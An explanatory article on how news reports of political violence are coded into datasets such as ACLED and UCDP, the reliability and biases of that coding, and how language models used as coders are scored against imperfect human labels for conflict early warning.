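# Reliability and Bias of Language Models That Code Political Violence for Early Warning

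## From a news report to a conflict warning

Conflict early warning means estimating where political violence is likely to break out or get worse, early enough for governments, the United Nations and aid agencies to act. The estimates rest largely on records of past violence that show who attacked whom, where and when, and how many people died. People have made most of the trusted records by hand, reading news and field reports and filling in one table row, called an event record, for each incident. Turning a report into an event record by fixed rules is called coding, and the written rules make up a codebook. Computer programs have done some coding since the 1990s, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now do much more of it.

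The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, produces the forecasts at the end of this process. Each month, it predicts the number of deaths for every month up to three years ahead. It also estimates the probability that violence will pass set thresholds (PRIO, *VIEWS* page). Its country forecasts cover the world, and its finer forecasts, for squares about 55 km on a side, cover Africa and the Middle East. For 2026, PRIO (2025) projected 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine/Israel and 4,300 in Sudan.

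### What the datasets count as an event

Numbers like these start from human-coded datasets, which are collections of event records that trained people make and review. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) counts a single altercation at one named place on one day as one event of political violence, even if nobody died. Five days of fighting over a town therefore count as five events. ACLED has six event types, including battles, which are violent clashes between organised armed groups, and violence against civilians, which covers attacks by an organised armed group on unarmed people.

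The Georeferenced Event Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP GED) is narrower. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) defines an event as an incident in which an organised actor used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. The two parties, which UCDP calls a "dyad", must also have passed 25 deaths in at least one calendar year. Once they have, the dataset covers all their deadly events, including those from quieter years. UCDP sorts violence into state-based (a government is one of the warring parties), non-state (two armed groups fight each other) and one-sided (a government or a named group kills civilians). Its stated aim is comparison across countries and years, which is different from giving the fullest possible picture of one war.

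The Global Terrorism Database (GTD) records terrorist attacks by non-state actors, so it excludes massacres by soldiers. START, the University of Maryland consortium that maintains the database, uses several coded criteria instead of a single definition of terrorism, and users can choose which criteria to apply. Users can also exclude incidents that lack the detail needed to distinguish terrorism from insurgency.

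Machine-coded datasets use a different definition of "event". In GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone), ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System) and its successor POLECAT, an event is one action by one actor towards another, such as a threat, an attack, a retreat or an offer to mediate. A deadly incident usually contains several of these. Högbladh therefore equates one UCDP event with a bundle of events in a dataset such as ICEWS, and comparing raw row counts between the two kinds of dataset is of very little use. Coverage also differs. POLECAT uses international news in English or machine-translated from Arabic, Chinese, French, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, so it misses stories that appear only in Hausa or Burmese.

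One newer service, still in beta, falls between the two kinds. According to GDELT Cloud's *What is Conflict Data?*, software builds the service's records from GDELT's stream of articles and sorts them into ACLED's categories, without using any of ACLED's data. The categories have the same names as ACLED's but not always the same definitions. GDELT Cloud describes an "attack" on civilians as lethal violence or assassination, whereas ACLED also counts beatings and torture as violence against civilians.

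### One report, step by step

Suppose an international news agency publishes this sentence on a Monday: "Gunmen killed dozens of villagers near the town of Orlam over the weekend, a district official said." The town and the attack are invented.

Some political violence never reaches the news. According to ACLED's *FAQs* (2023), reporters cannot or will not go to some remote and dangerous places, and international media favour large or sensational events. Events near cities tend to get better coverage (the urban skew). Published reports may also be slanted, because armed groups have reason to exaggerate their own successes and play down their opponents'.

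Someone then has to find the sentence. UCDP's coders search Factiva, a commercial news archive, for forms of "kill", "die", "injure", "dead", "death" and "massacre", plus "wounded". A report that attackers "gunned down" twenty villagers would not turn up if it contained none of these words. (UCDP's separate search for Indian newspapers does include "gunned".) The coders then search local media, aid groups and social media accounts to settle unclear cases. ACLED's researchers work through thousands of sources in more than 75 languages, including local partner organisations that collect their own information. Either method can miss the attack if the only outlet that covered it is not among the sources it uses.

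The search also returns articles about road accidents, anniversaries of old massacres and warnings of violence that has not happened. *ConfliBERT* (Brandt, Alsarra and colleagues, 2024) treats filtering these out as the first of three coding tasks, before identifying the event and filling in its details. Either a person or a model that scores each article's relevance can do the filtering. If the filter is too strict, it discards the Orlam report, and later steps that use only the filtered articles cannot recover it. If it is too loose, an article marking ten years since another massacre is coded as a new attack.

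On Tuesday the army announces that its troops killed 30 insurgents in a clash in Orlam district. A coder must decide whether this is the incident already reported. ACLED usually combines what the same actors did in the same place on the same day into one event, and UCDP interprets all the reports on an incident together. Neither rule is enough here, because the two accounts disagree about who died. Counting one incident twice adds a second event and another 30 deaths to the district's record, while merging two separate incidents leaves a massacre recorded as part of a battle.

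Say the coder keeps them apart and turns to the agency's sentence alone. The two codebooks turn it into different records.

| Words in the report | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| "dozens" | 12 deaths | 24 deaths |
| "over the weekend" | one date, marked as approximate | Saturday to Sunday, marked as approximate |
| "near the town of Orlam" | Orlam's coordinates, marked as approximate | Orlam's coordinates, marked as within about 25 km |
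| "gunmen" | "Unidentified Armed Group" | party unknown, needs checking |
| "villagers" | violence against civilians | one-sided violence, if a government or named group was responsible |

Both death tolls for Orlam are products of coding rules rather than established counts. When a reported figure is vague or disputed, ACLED uses the lowest reading until better information is available. UCDP records low, best and high estimates for each event and uses a fixed table to convert vague words into numbers. It codes "hundreds" as 200, while ACLED codes it as 100. When a language model is asked how many people died, there is no correct answer until someone specifies the codebook.

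The type of event is no more certain. If a later report adds that village guards fired back, ACLED's coder may record a battle, add the dead villagers to its total and leave the civilian targeting column blank, unless there is evidence of a separate attack on civilians. Coders can also make mistakes about places. Högbladh concedes that UCDP's coders are experts in the procedure but seldom in local geography, and can misread words like "area" or "zone". If the official had given one total for three villages, UCDP would have created three events and split the deaths between them as evenly as possible. Some figures in the dataset therefore appear in no report, which matters when researchers score a model against them.

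Review catches part of this. ACLED publishes weekly after several internal checks and keeps correcting old records for months or years. UCDP's provisional monthly release has looser entry rules than its yearly GED. It flags possible duplicates, as well as doubts about the type of violence, the parties, the deaths, the source or the location (Högbladh, 2026, *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook*). UCDP publishes the GED after further research and more than 50 automatic tests, none of which may change a record without a human coder. The Orlam attack could enter the monthly data with a flag on its parties, but it would probably stay out of the GED unless someone identified the gunmen. More checking before release lengthens the reporting delay, the time between an event and its first appearance in a dataset, but less checking leaves forecasters working from records that will later change.

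VIEWS then adds up UCDP's best estimates by month for each country and each grid cell. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that the total is zero for 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months. A single record can determine whether a cell is counted as peaceful or violent that month. If the coder knew only the province and used its central point, the 24 deaths may be assigned to a cell where nothing happened, while the right cell stays at zero. If the weekend ran across the end of a month, UCDP's monthly files list the attack in both months, and an analyst who combines the files without removing the duplicate counts it twice.

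The coder's choice of event type has a larger effect at this step. The challenge that Hegre and colleagues describe covers only deaths in state-based conflict, as do PRIO's projections for 2026. The deaths in the Orlam attack therefore count toward the total that VIEWS predicts if the coder records the attack as part of a clash with the army, but not if the coder records it as a massacre of civilians. In the second case, the attack may still serve as a predictor.

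To make its forecasts, VIEWS combines the history of violence with data on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions. Outbreaks are hard to predict even with good records. In an earlier VIEWS competition to predict changes in deaths, a model that always predicted no change beat most of the entries on common measures. PRIO notes that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. Identifying the deadliest countries is easier than predicting changes in deaths, because wars that are deadly one year are often deadly the next.

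In the last step, people decide whether a forecast warrants a warning. Several governments and international organisations already include forecasts in the dashboards their staff consult. A single expected figure can mislead staff, because an average of 1.2 deaths could mean a 60% chance of two deaths or a 1% chance of 120. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked forecasting teams for a distribution of possible values, since users often most need to know about a small chance of catastrophe. Staff may also show what psychologists call automation bias, trusting a figure because a machine produced it even when other evidence should make them doubt it.

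### From dictionaries to language models

The first automated coders, such as the Kansas Event Data System, used dictionaries, which were long lists of actors and verb phrases compiled by people. A program matched these lists against the grammar of a sentence, coding "rebels" as the source, "attacked" as the action and "convoy" as the target. It could not identify an armed group missing from the list, and Brandt and colleagues call keeping the lists current unsustainable. The next generation built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns general patterns of language by filling in missing words, and researchers then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of one task. The developers of one such model, ConfliBERT, trained it on 33.7 gigabytes of expert-selected English text about politics and conflict before fine-tuning it for particular tasks, and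 they have also built Spanish and Arabic versions. Models of this kind are fast and run on ordinary hardware, but they usually need new labelled examples when the categories change. General language models such as GPT, Claude or Llama can follow a codebook written in plain language without any labelled examples, an approach known as zero-shot. Researchers can also fine-tune these models.

### How to score a coder

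Testing any of these systems means comparing its output with expert-made records. In a hypothetical example, experts judge that 100 of 1,000 news reports describe violence against civilians, and a model flags 120.

| | Experts: yes | Experts: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model: no | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Here it is 0.73.

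With several categories, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the categories' F1 scores, which gives each category equal weight however rare it is. In the table, the "no" category has an F1 of 0.97 and the other category has 0.73, so macro-F1 is about 0.85. Macro-F1 can be high even when one of several categories has a low F1.

Accuracy alone overstates the model's performance. The model agrees with the experts on 940 of 1,000 reports, but a model that always answered "no" would agree on 900 while missing every report the experts coded "yes". Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is 80.4% here, given how often the model and the experts each answer "yes" and "no". Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.940 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. A model that always answered "no" would have a kappa of zero.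 Researchers also use kappa to compare two human coders, which gives some idea of how much agreement a codebook allows.

All of these scores measure agreement with the experts' answers in a dataset, so a model that reproduces the dataset's mistakes scores well.

### Reading a report or remembering an event

Studies of language models and conflict data mix two different tasks. In extraction, the researcher supplies a text and the model returns an event record from it. Anyone can check the record against the text, for example to see whether an official said "dozens". In the other task, the researcher supplies no text and asks, for instance, how many people died in Orlam in a given month. The answer depends on the model's training data, which may contain almost nothing about a little-reported massacre. A wrong answer is therefore evidence about the model's memory, but little evidence about how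 well it would code a report it was given.

News archives and parts of the human-coded datasets circulate widely online, so a model that codes a report about a well-known attack from 2015 may already have seen the attack, or even its event record, in training. Part of a high extraction score could then come from memory. Tests on events that happened after the model's training ended avoid this problem. They are also closer to the real job, because an early-warning system has to code recent attacks. A model with web search can find reports of those attacks itself, but it is then also choosing and filtering sources, and a score for extraction alone does not measure those steps.

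## How reliable the human-coded datasets are

Two trained coders who read the same documents with the same codebook often record different events. Ruggeri, Gizelis and Dorussen (2011) measured this using the UN Secretary-General's reports on peacekeeping missions. *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets* (Demarest and Langer 2019), a review of how errors get into conflict data, reports that when the coders worked independently, only 18–41% of the relevant events were picked out by both coders. The team then changed its method so that team leaders marked the relevant events and assistants only filled in the details.

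Protest researchers have achieved higher overlap between coders. In a project on four Western European countries, both coders in a pair recorded around 60% of protest events in newspapers, and a follow-up project reached about 70%. Even these figures imply that coders missed many events. Suppose that overlap is the number of events both coders found divided by the number at least one found, that every recorded event is real, and that the two coders miss events independently. If each coder finds a share r of the events, the overlap is r² ÷ (1 − (1 − r)²), which simplifies to r ÷ (2 − r). Each coder then found 75% of the events if the overlap is 60%, and about 31% if it is 18%. The true shares are probably lower, because coders are likely to overlook the same small incidents.

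Coders agree more once they are describing the same event. In some of the published tests that Demarest and Langer collected, kappas for the type of event, the actors, the deaths and the cause were in the range usually called "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). Other tests used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, and the values for type, actors and deaths were below 0.77. Finding events therefore seems harder than describing them. Testing a model only on reports of events already in a dataset leaves out the step on which human coders disagree most.

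Many conflict datasets on developing countries publish no agreement scores, and Demarest and Langer list the scores behind the best-known datasets as a subject for future research. According to Högbladh, UCDP's coders are full-time, long-term employees who meet at least once a week to resolve inconsistencies. These meetings make coders more consistent, but they can also spread mistakes. If every coder misreads a rule in the same way, agreement scores can't reveal the error.

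### Coders' habits and shortcuts

One such habit is trusting familiar sources. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop in which 15 UCDP coders regarded new sources as more uncertain than sources with a long history of reporting. This caution is sensible, but it puts attacks covered only by a new outlet at a disadvantage.

Coders also search harder for deaths in some conflicts than in others. UCDP does follow-up searches on unclear events and on conflicts that would count as active with a few more deaths. A conflict with 22 known deaths in a year will therefore probably get more attention than one with eight. The extra work keeps UCDP from leaving out a conflict by accident, but it also makes a death more likely to enter the data if it happens in a conflict near the threshold.

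Coders also handle ambiguity unevenly. When reports contradict each other, the coder usually merges them into one event and fills the gaps from other sources or personal background knowledge. Weidmann and Rød (2015), in *Making uncertainty explicit*, warn that this makes the data hard to replicate. They propose coding each report separately and merging the reports afterwards, so that users can see the contradictions and change the merging rule. Projects use different rules for conflicting death tolls, with ACLED taking the lowest and the Social Conflict in Africa Database taking the mean. A stricter definition does not solve the problem, because a definition that requires more details is harder to apply to a vague report.

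UCDP and ACLED also assign different numbers to vague reports of deaths. UCDP codes "many" deaths as 3, whereas ACLED's 2017 rules coded them as 10, but for "dozens" UCDP uses the higher figure. No single multiplier can therefore convert one dataset's death tolls into the other's.

Identifying the perpetrator requires the most judgement. The report from Orlam mentioned only "gunmen", but a coder who has followed the district for years may have a good idea who they were. UCDP lets coders cite sources published before an event if they help to establish responsibility. Such inferences may often be right, but coders may also blame unclaimed massacres on a group known for committing them, and the resulting records then seem to confirm its reputation. Coders also use context to classify the type of violence. UCDP codes imprecise shelling in an armed conflict as state-based violence unless the reports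 or the context make clear that the attackers were targeting civilians. Users of the finished records can also misidentify perpetrators. ACLED (2023) notes in its codebook that the actor in the first column is not necessarily the aggressor, so a researcher who assumes it is will mislabel some attacks.

Evidence on fatigue is thinner. Demarest and Langer mention inattentiveness as a cause of random misses and recommend having two people code 5–10% of the material at regular intervals. A project that waits until the end to do this may have to discard or recode much of its data. Drift, or gradual change in coding, is easier to document. Högbladh reports that UCDP's coding rules have changed over the years and that some dates and other details are less precise as a result, especially for 2002 and 2003, when the programme reorganised. The same model could therefore score differently on data from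 2002 and 2022 partly because the human coding changed.

### The dispute between ACLED and UCDP

In 2023, Clionadh Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared ACLED, their own dataset, with three others, including UCDP GED. They argued that differences in scope, sources and coding choices hide much of the world's political violence. In their view, political violence keeps changing, so a dataset that fits new events into fixed definitions will miss some conflicts. They also criticised UCDP for relying on Factiva and international media. They argued that adding new media and local partners had dramatically changed the picture of the war in Syria in 2017.

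UCDP's director replied in *Measurement Sophistry* (Öberg 2025) that Raleigh and colleagues had misunderstood both the purpose of the dataset and its contents. UCDP does not try to cover all political violence, and Öberg argues that including other kinds would give a researcher studying the causes of civil war a worse measure. Öberg adds that UCDP finds events in more than a thousand sources a year, many of them local or national. For its 2017 events, UCDP had used all but one of the sources that Raleigh and colleagues listed for Syria.

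Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) re-examined the same cases in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*. They concluded that most of the differences came from auxiliary coding rules (the secondary rules that settle unclear cases), different standards for judging sources, and misrepresentations of UCDP's data in the 2023 article, rather than from sources or inclusion thresholds.

In the most striking case, Raleigh and colleagues reported that ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths in Mexico in 2021, more than 81% of all the violent deaths it recorded there, while UCDP recorded only 28. If that were right, a warning system using UCDP's data would have almost completely missed one of the most dangerous places in the world for civilians.

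The figure of 28 covers only one-sided violence (deliberate attacks on civilians). UCDP also records civilians who die in fighting between armed groups, such as drug cartels. According to Öberg, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths in Mexico that year from non-state and one-sided violence together. It classed 110 of the dead as civilians, 262 as gang members and more than 18,000 as unknown, because the sources usually did not show who the victims were. ACLED's percentage implies a total of about 8,320 deaths (6,739 ÷ 0.81), less than half of UCDP's.

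The two datasets do not necessarily contradict each other on civilian deaths. UCDP's figures allow for anything from 110 civilian deaths to more than 18,000, and ACLED's 6,739 falls inside that range. The projects differ in how much evidence they require before they call a victim a civilian. Their total death counts are harder to reconcile. Scope alone cannot explain the gap, since the dataset with the wider definition has the lower total.

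A language model's measured accuracy can depend on which of the two standards it is compared with. Suppose an article reports that five men were found shot beside a road in an area where two cartels are fighting, but doesn't say who they were. A model that codes them as civilians may agree with ACLED but not UCDP, and a model that answers "unknown" may do the reverse. Neither result would show which model had interpreted the article more accurately.

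Raleigh and colleagues also wrote in the 2023 article that UCDP leaves out the Pokot militia in Kenya, to which ACLED linked more than 600 deaths between 1997 and 2020. Öberg replied that UCDP records nine conflicts between the Pokot and other ethnic groups in that period, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED does.

Öberg is more convincing on the figures for Mexico and the Pokot, but Raleigh and colleagues' broader point about scope still holds. Öberg agrees that definitions determine which conflicts appear in a dataset, and sees this as their purpose. An aid agency that wants warning of any threat to civilians has good reason to prefer ACLED's wider scope, as does a researcher comparing civil wars over 30 years to prefer UCDP's. Both sides also have a dataset to defend. Öberg objects that other datasets cannot be judged against ACLED because it is not a record of the truth. Neither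 is UCDP, so its higher death tolls in Mexico and Kenya are not evidence that it is more accurate.

### What UCDP's death estimates mean

UCDP's low, best and high estimates come from rules about sources and are not a statistical margin of error. The low figure is the most conservative one in the source material, the best figure is the most reliable, and the high figure is the highest that coders consider credible. If an army spokesman with reason to play down a clash reports 10 deaths, a hospital reports 17 and the rebels claim 40, the coder would typically enter 10, 17 and 40, unless the rebels' claim seemed unreasonable.

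If a trusted source gives the only available figure, all three estimates are the same. Vesco and colleagues found that this was the most common pattern. An event with one report can therefore look more certain than an event with three conflicting reports, even though coders know less about it.

If an event has only a probable link to the warring parties, or might duplicate another event, UCDP coders may enter zero for the low and best estimates of deaths and count the deaths only in the high estimate. Vesco and colleagues found about 21,000 such cases among roughly 294,000 events. VIEWS adds up the best estimates, so an attack can be in UCDP's dataset but add nothing to the total that VIEWS is designed to predict.

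Some UCDP entries record only the deaths that remain after subtracting those already coded in other entries. If a government says that 29 people died in clashes over six days, and UCDP has already coded incidents from those days with 18 deaths, the entry for the government's statement will show 11. A model that extracts 29 from the statement is correct, but a test against the dataset would mark it wrong. Subtraction can also leave the high estimate below the best estimate, which happens in about 1% of events.

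None of these figures gives a true margin of error, so Vesco and colleagues asked UCDP's own coders to estimate one. Thirteen coders completed the survey in May and June 2023. They saw a series of best estimates, from 0 to 100,000 deaths, and judged how likely the true number was to fall within various ranges. They did this for each type of violence, and for countries with good and poor information. For an event recorded with 13 deaths, one coder gave a 64% chance that the figure was exactly right, a 19% chance of 14 to 24 deaths, and a 12% chance of 4 to 12.

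The researchers then fitted a probability curve to the answers. The best fit combined a spike at the recorded number with a curve that has a longer tail towards higher numbers. The coders' answers implied an undercount for most events, with an average of about two actual deaths when one was recorded and about 130 when 100 were recorded. Above roughly 23,000 deaths, the answers pointed to a slight overcount. "Dozens" was a partial exception at lower numbers, because coders suspected that media using the word sometimes exaggerate.

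Coders' doubts about small events can therefore add up to a large difference in a country's total. The researchers drew a random death toll for each event from its fitted curve, summed the results for a country, and repeated this 1,000 times. For state-based violence in Syria from 2020 to 2022, which consisted mostly of small events, the estimated total was almost 60% higher than UCDP's. For Ethiopia in the same years, where one entry alone accounted for about 75,000 deaths, the average estimate was close to UCDP's total but much less certain. There was about a 10% chance that UCDP's figure was too low by at least 10,000 deaths, and about the same chance that it was too high by that much.

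*The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the study, presents the method as a correction for UCDP's tendency to underestimate deaths. The method is useful, but it relies on the opinions of the people who made the data, so any mistaken belief they share will affect the fitted curves. The simulation also draws each event separately, so errors in different events tend to cancel out. If one source undercounts deaths in hundreds of events, those errors will not cancel out, and the range for a country will be too narrow. The survey cannot estimate deaths in events that no source reports, and its results apply only to UCDP.

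However, one outside comparison suggests that news reports may slightly exaggerate casualties. Weidmann's 2015 study, as summarised by Demarest and Langer, matched UCDP's events in Afghanistan with US military records. For most events, the military's casualty figure fell between UCDP's low and high estimates. When the two sources differed, UCDP's figure was more often the higher one. Military records have their own biases, and findings from Afghanistan may not hold elsewhere. Still, the comparison is a reason not to multiply every UCDP death toll by the same factor and treat the result as the truth.

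### How errors in the labels distort a model's score

Researchers who test coding software often call the human labels "ground truth". In *Measurement of event data from text*, Brandt and Sianan (2025) use the term both for what actually happened and for what a text says happened. A row in ACLED or UCDP can differ from both, and Brandt and Sianan acknowledge that human coders are imperfect.

Errors in the human labels lower a good model's measured accuracy. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the model is right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the model's measured accuracy is 86%, because it agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86). A perfect model would score 90%. In this simple case, the test understates the models' accuracy but still ranks them correctly.

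The ranking can be wrong when a model has learned to repeat the human coders' errors. Suppose now that, in the hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, the human coders missed 15 of the 100 that describe violence against civilians and wrongly included 15 others, so the dataset still has 100 "yes" labels. Three models then code the reports. The first makes no mistakes. The second finds 90 of the 100 true cases and wrongly flags 10 reports, with errors unrelated to those of the human coders. The third repeats 13 of the coders' 15 misses and 13 of their 15 wrong inclusions, and makes no other mistakes.

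| Model | F1 against the truth | F1 against the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Makes its own mistakes | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Copies most of the dataset's mistakes | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The model that copies the dataset gets by far the highest measured score but is the least accurate of the three. It agrees with the dataset on 98 of the 100 "yes" labels, but 13 of those 98 are wrong. The perfect model loses 15 points because it doesn't repeat the human coders' mistakes. In rarer categories, a few wrong labels distort the measured score more. If only 10 reports truly belong to a category and the dataset wrongly includes another 10, a perfect model will have a measured recall of 50%.

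A model fine-tuned on UCDP records can learn the number UCDP assigns to "dozens", and one fine-tuned on ACLED records can learn ACLED's. Each will score higher against its own dataset than a model that answers "more than 20, exact number unknown", even though nobody has counted the dead. This is fine if the goal is to extend that dataset, because records made by the same rules are easier to compare. It becomes a problem when someone takes the higher score as evidence that the model gives a more accurate account of what happened. A fair comparison with a zero-shot model should at least give that model the same codebook, including the table that converts vague numbers.

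Researchers can check for copied errors by asking experts to recode reports without seeing either the dataset's label or the model's answer. Rechecking only the reports on which the model and the dataset disagree takes less work, but it can mislead. In the example, the third model disagrees with the dataset on four reports and is right about all four. Experts who reviewed only those four would conclude that the model was better than the human coders, and they would miss the 26 mistakes that the model shares with the dataset. The experts therefore also need to recode a random sample of the reports on which the two agree.

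## Violence that is never reported, and the urban skew

Having experts recode news reports can't reveal attacks that nobody reported. In 2004, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas argued that research on civil wars has an urban bias because most of the fighting takes place in the countryside, while most of the people who write about it, and most of their sources, are in cities. Measuring how much violence goes unreported requires a second record of the same conflict that doesn't depend on the news, such as military logs, interviews with survivors or the files of a local human rights group.

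Comparisons of this kind show that some attacks are missing from the dataset and others are mapped to the wrong point, such as the district capital or the middle of the district, because the report named nothing smaller. Missing attacks lower the recorded national death toll, and only another source can supply them. Misplaced attacks shift deaths from one area to another without changing the national total, and a more careful reading of the same report will sometimes correct the location.

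### Why attacks go unreported

*Unreported Realities* (Parkinson 2023) draws on interviews with 15 journalists working in the Middle East and Africa to distinguish two kinds of bias. Access bias comes from where reporters can safely go and what governments let them publish, while editorial bias comes from what outlets think will sell.

Reporters' access depends partly on money. At one point, the *Washington Post*'s "bureau chief in Africa" was a single reporter in Nairobi. Access also depends on safety. Agence France-Presse stopped sending journalists into rebel-held parts of Syria, and stopped buying freelance work from there to avoid encouraging people to go. Over half of Parkinson's interviewees had received credible threats from governments, armed groups or both. In Mexico, reporters responded to growing violence against the media by giving fewer specifics about organised crime, so an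 attack there can reach the news without the place names and actors that a coder needs.

Governments also block reporting directly. *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets* (Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) cites a journalist in Pakistan who said that military restrictions keep most militant attacks out of the mainstream media unless the attacks are large and happen in cities. Other governments shut down the internet during unrest.

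Even when a reporter learns of an attack, an editor may not want the story. One journalist told Shaver and colleagues that attacks killing six or ten soldiers in Burkina Faso no longer make international headlines because they happen too often. This is a problem for early warning. If attacks have to be deadlier to make the news as a war gets worse, the number of recorded events can level off while the violence is still growing. Editors' interests also shift. Freelancers covering Syria complained that editors wanted only stories with an Islamic State element.

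Von Borzyskowski and Wahman (2019) found in *Systematic Measurement Error in Election Violence Data* that the media under-report violence before elections compared with violence after them. Parkinson concludes that reporting varies too much between places and over time for users to assume one stable bias.

### What other records contain

Christian Davenport and Patrick Ball (2002) compared three lists of killings in Guatemala from 1977 to 1995, drawn from newspapers, human rights organisations and later interviews with witnesses. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the differences. Newspapers concentrated on cities, because rural reporting was expensive, interested readers less and risked trouble with the censors. Human rights groups emphasised events with many victims, depended on local contacts and often reported late.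 The interviews gave a mainly rural picture. The same war therefore looks urban or rural depending on which list an analyst uses, and none of the three is a neutral benchmark for the other two.

Shaver and colleagues measured a similar gap in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Excluding military operations, ACLED, the GTD and a RAND database together contained 4,516 attacks from 2000 to March 2023. The researchers found another 4,191 by searching a Hebrew-language news site, government lists and the records of organisations sympathetic to each side. The existing datasets included 72% of the fatal attacks but only 50% of the non-fatal ones. They included nearly all the shootings and almost none of the attacks with rocks. Coverage was also better inside Israel than in the occupied West Bank, which had about four times as many attacks.

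Many of the extra attacks were minor, so the doubling overstates how incomplete the data on deaths are. Organisations that take sides also have reasons to exaggerate, and the researchers discarded many entries that described only insults or gave too little detail.

In a second test, the team paid seven freelance journalists in five countries to log every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not anyone would publish it. The team then looked for the same incidents in ACLED. The table gives ranges because the team was unsure which entries matched.

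| Country | Incidents the journalists logged | Of these, not in ACLED | ACLED's total for the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 184 | 113–140 | 587 |
| Peru | 34 | 19–21 | 169 |
| Zimbabwe | 31 | 18–20 | 24 |
| South Africa | 19 | 7–10 | 194 |
| Mozambique | 18 | 4–9 | 30 |

The missing incidents in Pakistan included 59 to 83 deaths in a single month, equal to 34% to 48% of the deaths ACLED had recorded. Many were in Balochistan, a remote province under tight army control. These results are striking because ACLED already uses local sources and partner organisations. They are also rough, because only one or two people per country kept the logs, for a short time, and the researchers chose countries partly by where they could find willing journalists. The figures show that large gaps exist, but they can't be used to estimate a typical rate.

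An earlier working paper by Shaver compared news-based datasets with administrative records from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines, South Africa and Syria. Under-reporting varied with the intensity of the violence, the weapon, the target and the perpetrator. It also affected violence that killed nobody. When the researchers reran published studies with news-based data instead of the original administrative records, they could not reproduce most of the results.

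Events without deaths have the weakest coverage. Croicu and Eck's *Reporting of Non-Fatal Conflict Events* compares news reports with observers' records from the ground of mass abductions in Nepal from 1996 to 2006 and troop movements in Darfur. News reports reproduced the broad pattern of abductions in Nepal but matched poorly at finer levels of place and time. In Darfur, the news-based dataset and the observers' records did not overlap at all. Abductions and troop movements could be early signs of worse violence, but a warning system that looks for them in the news may find very little.

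### Attacks in the wrong place

Demarest and Langer summarised the casualty figures from Weidmann's comparison of UCDP events with US military records. The comparison also measured the distance between the locations given in the two sources. In *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) expected reports to be less accurate when fewer people had seen an event, and the Afghan data confirmed this. According to his summary for Good Authority, a political science website, he matched 1,077 deadly clashes between the Taliban and coalition forces in 2008 and 2009 with a preliminary version of UCDP's data that used only news reports. He treated the military locations as correct because soldiers had recorded them by GPS.

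Only about half of the news-based locations were within 15 km of the right place. Errors grew with distance from densely populated areas. They were smaller for roadside bombs than for gunfights, probably because more people can safely see the aftermath of a bomb. The casualty figures agreed in about half of the pairs, and Weidmann found no systematic error in either direction. This weakens the suggestion in Demarest and Langer's summary that news reports exaggerate deaths.

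An error of 15 km can easily put an attack in the wrong square of a fine grid. If an attack at a random point in a square 55 km on a side, the size that VIEWS uses, is moved 15 km in a random direction, it ends up in another square about a third of the time. Half of the errors in Afghanistan were larger than 15 km, so if these assumptions hold, at least one attack in six would fall in the wrong square. Districts are safer units. According to Razakason and colleagues, Weidmann's results show that news-based data capture district-level patterns reasonably well but are much less accurate below that level. Weidmann had made a similar point against a 2010 study that found high agreement between media and military records on Afghanistan. The agreement disappeared when he used the finer units common in research on local violence.

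UCDP records how precise each attack's location is, so users can drop attacks with vague locations. However, these attacks are disproportionately rural, so dropping them makes the urban skew worse. Analysts can keep them by using larger geographic units, or by spreading each attack over all the grid squares where it could have happened.

### Human and machine coding in Colombia

Software lacks local knowledge and confuses towns that share a name, so it might handle remote places worse than people do. An earlier comparison found GDELT significantly less accurate than human-coded data for this reason. *Human Rights Violations in Space* (Stundal, Bagozzi and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on attacks against civilians by the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, between 2002 and 2009. It compared the machine-coded ICEWS and the human-coded UCDP GED with the records of CINEP, a Colombian research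 centre. CINEP uses national and regional newspapers, victims' testimony, and reports from government and other organisations, so its coverage is much fuller than that of the international news agencies.

For each of Colombia's 1,116 municipalities, the researchers checked whether each dataset recorded at least one such attack in the eight years. ICEWS agreed with CINEP in 73.4% of municipalities and GED in 78.5%. These percentages overstate how well both datasets detect attacks, because they count a municipality as agreement when neither the dataset nor CINEP recorded an attack there. Cohen's kappa was only between 0.20 and 0.40 for each dataset.

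ICEWS drew on more news sources and found more attacks than GED, but GED located those it found more accurately. These strengths roughly cancelled out in the researchers' statistical models, where the two datasets predicted CINEP's records about equally well. A municipality's population and the ruggedness of its terrain were related to under-reporting in both datasets. This suggests that much of the problem lay in the news reports rather than in the people or software that coded them.

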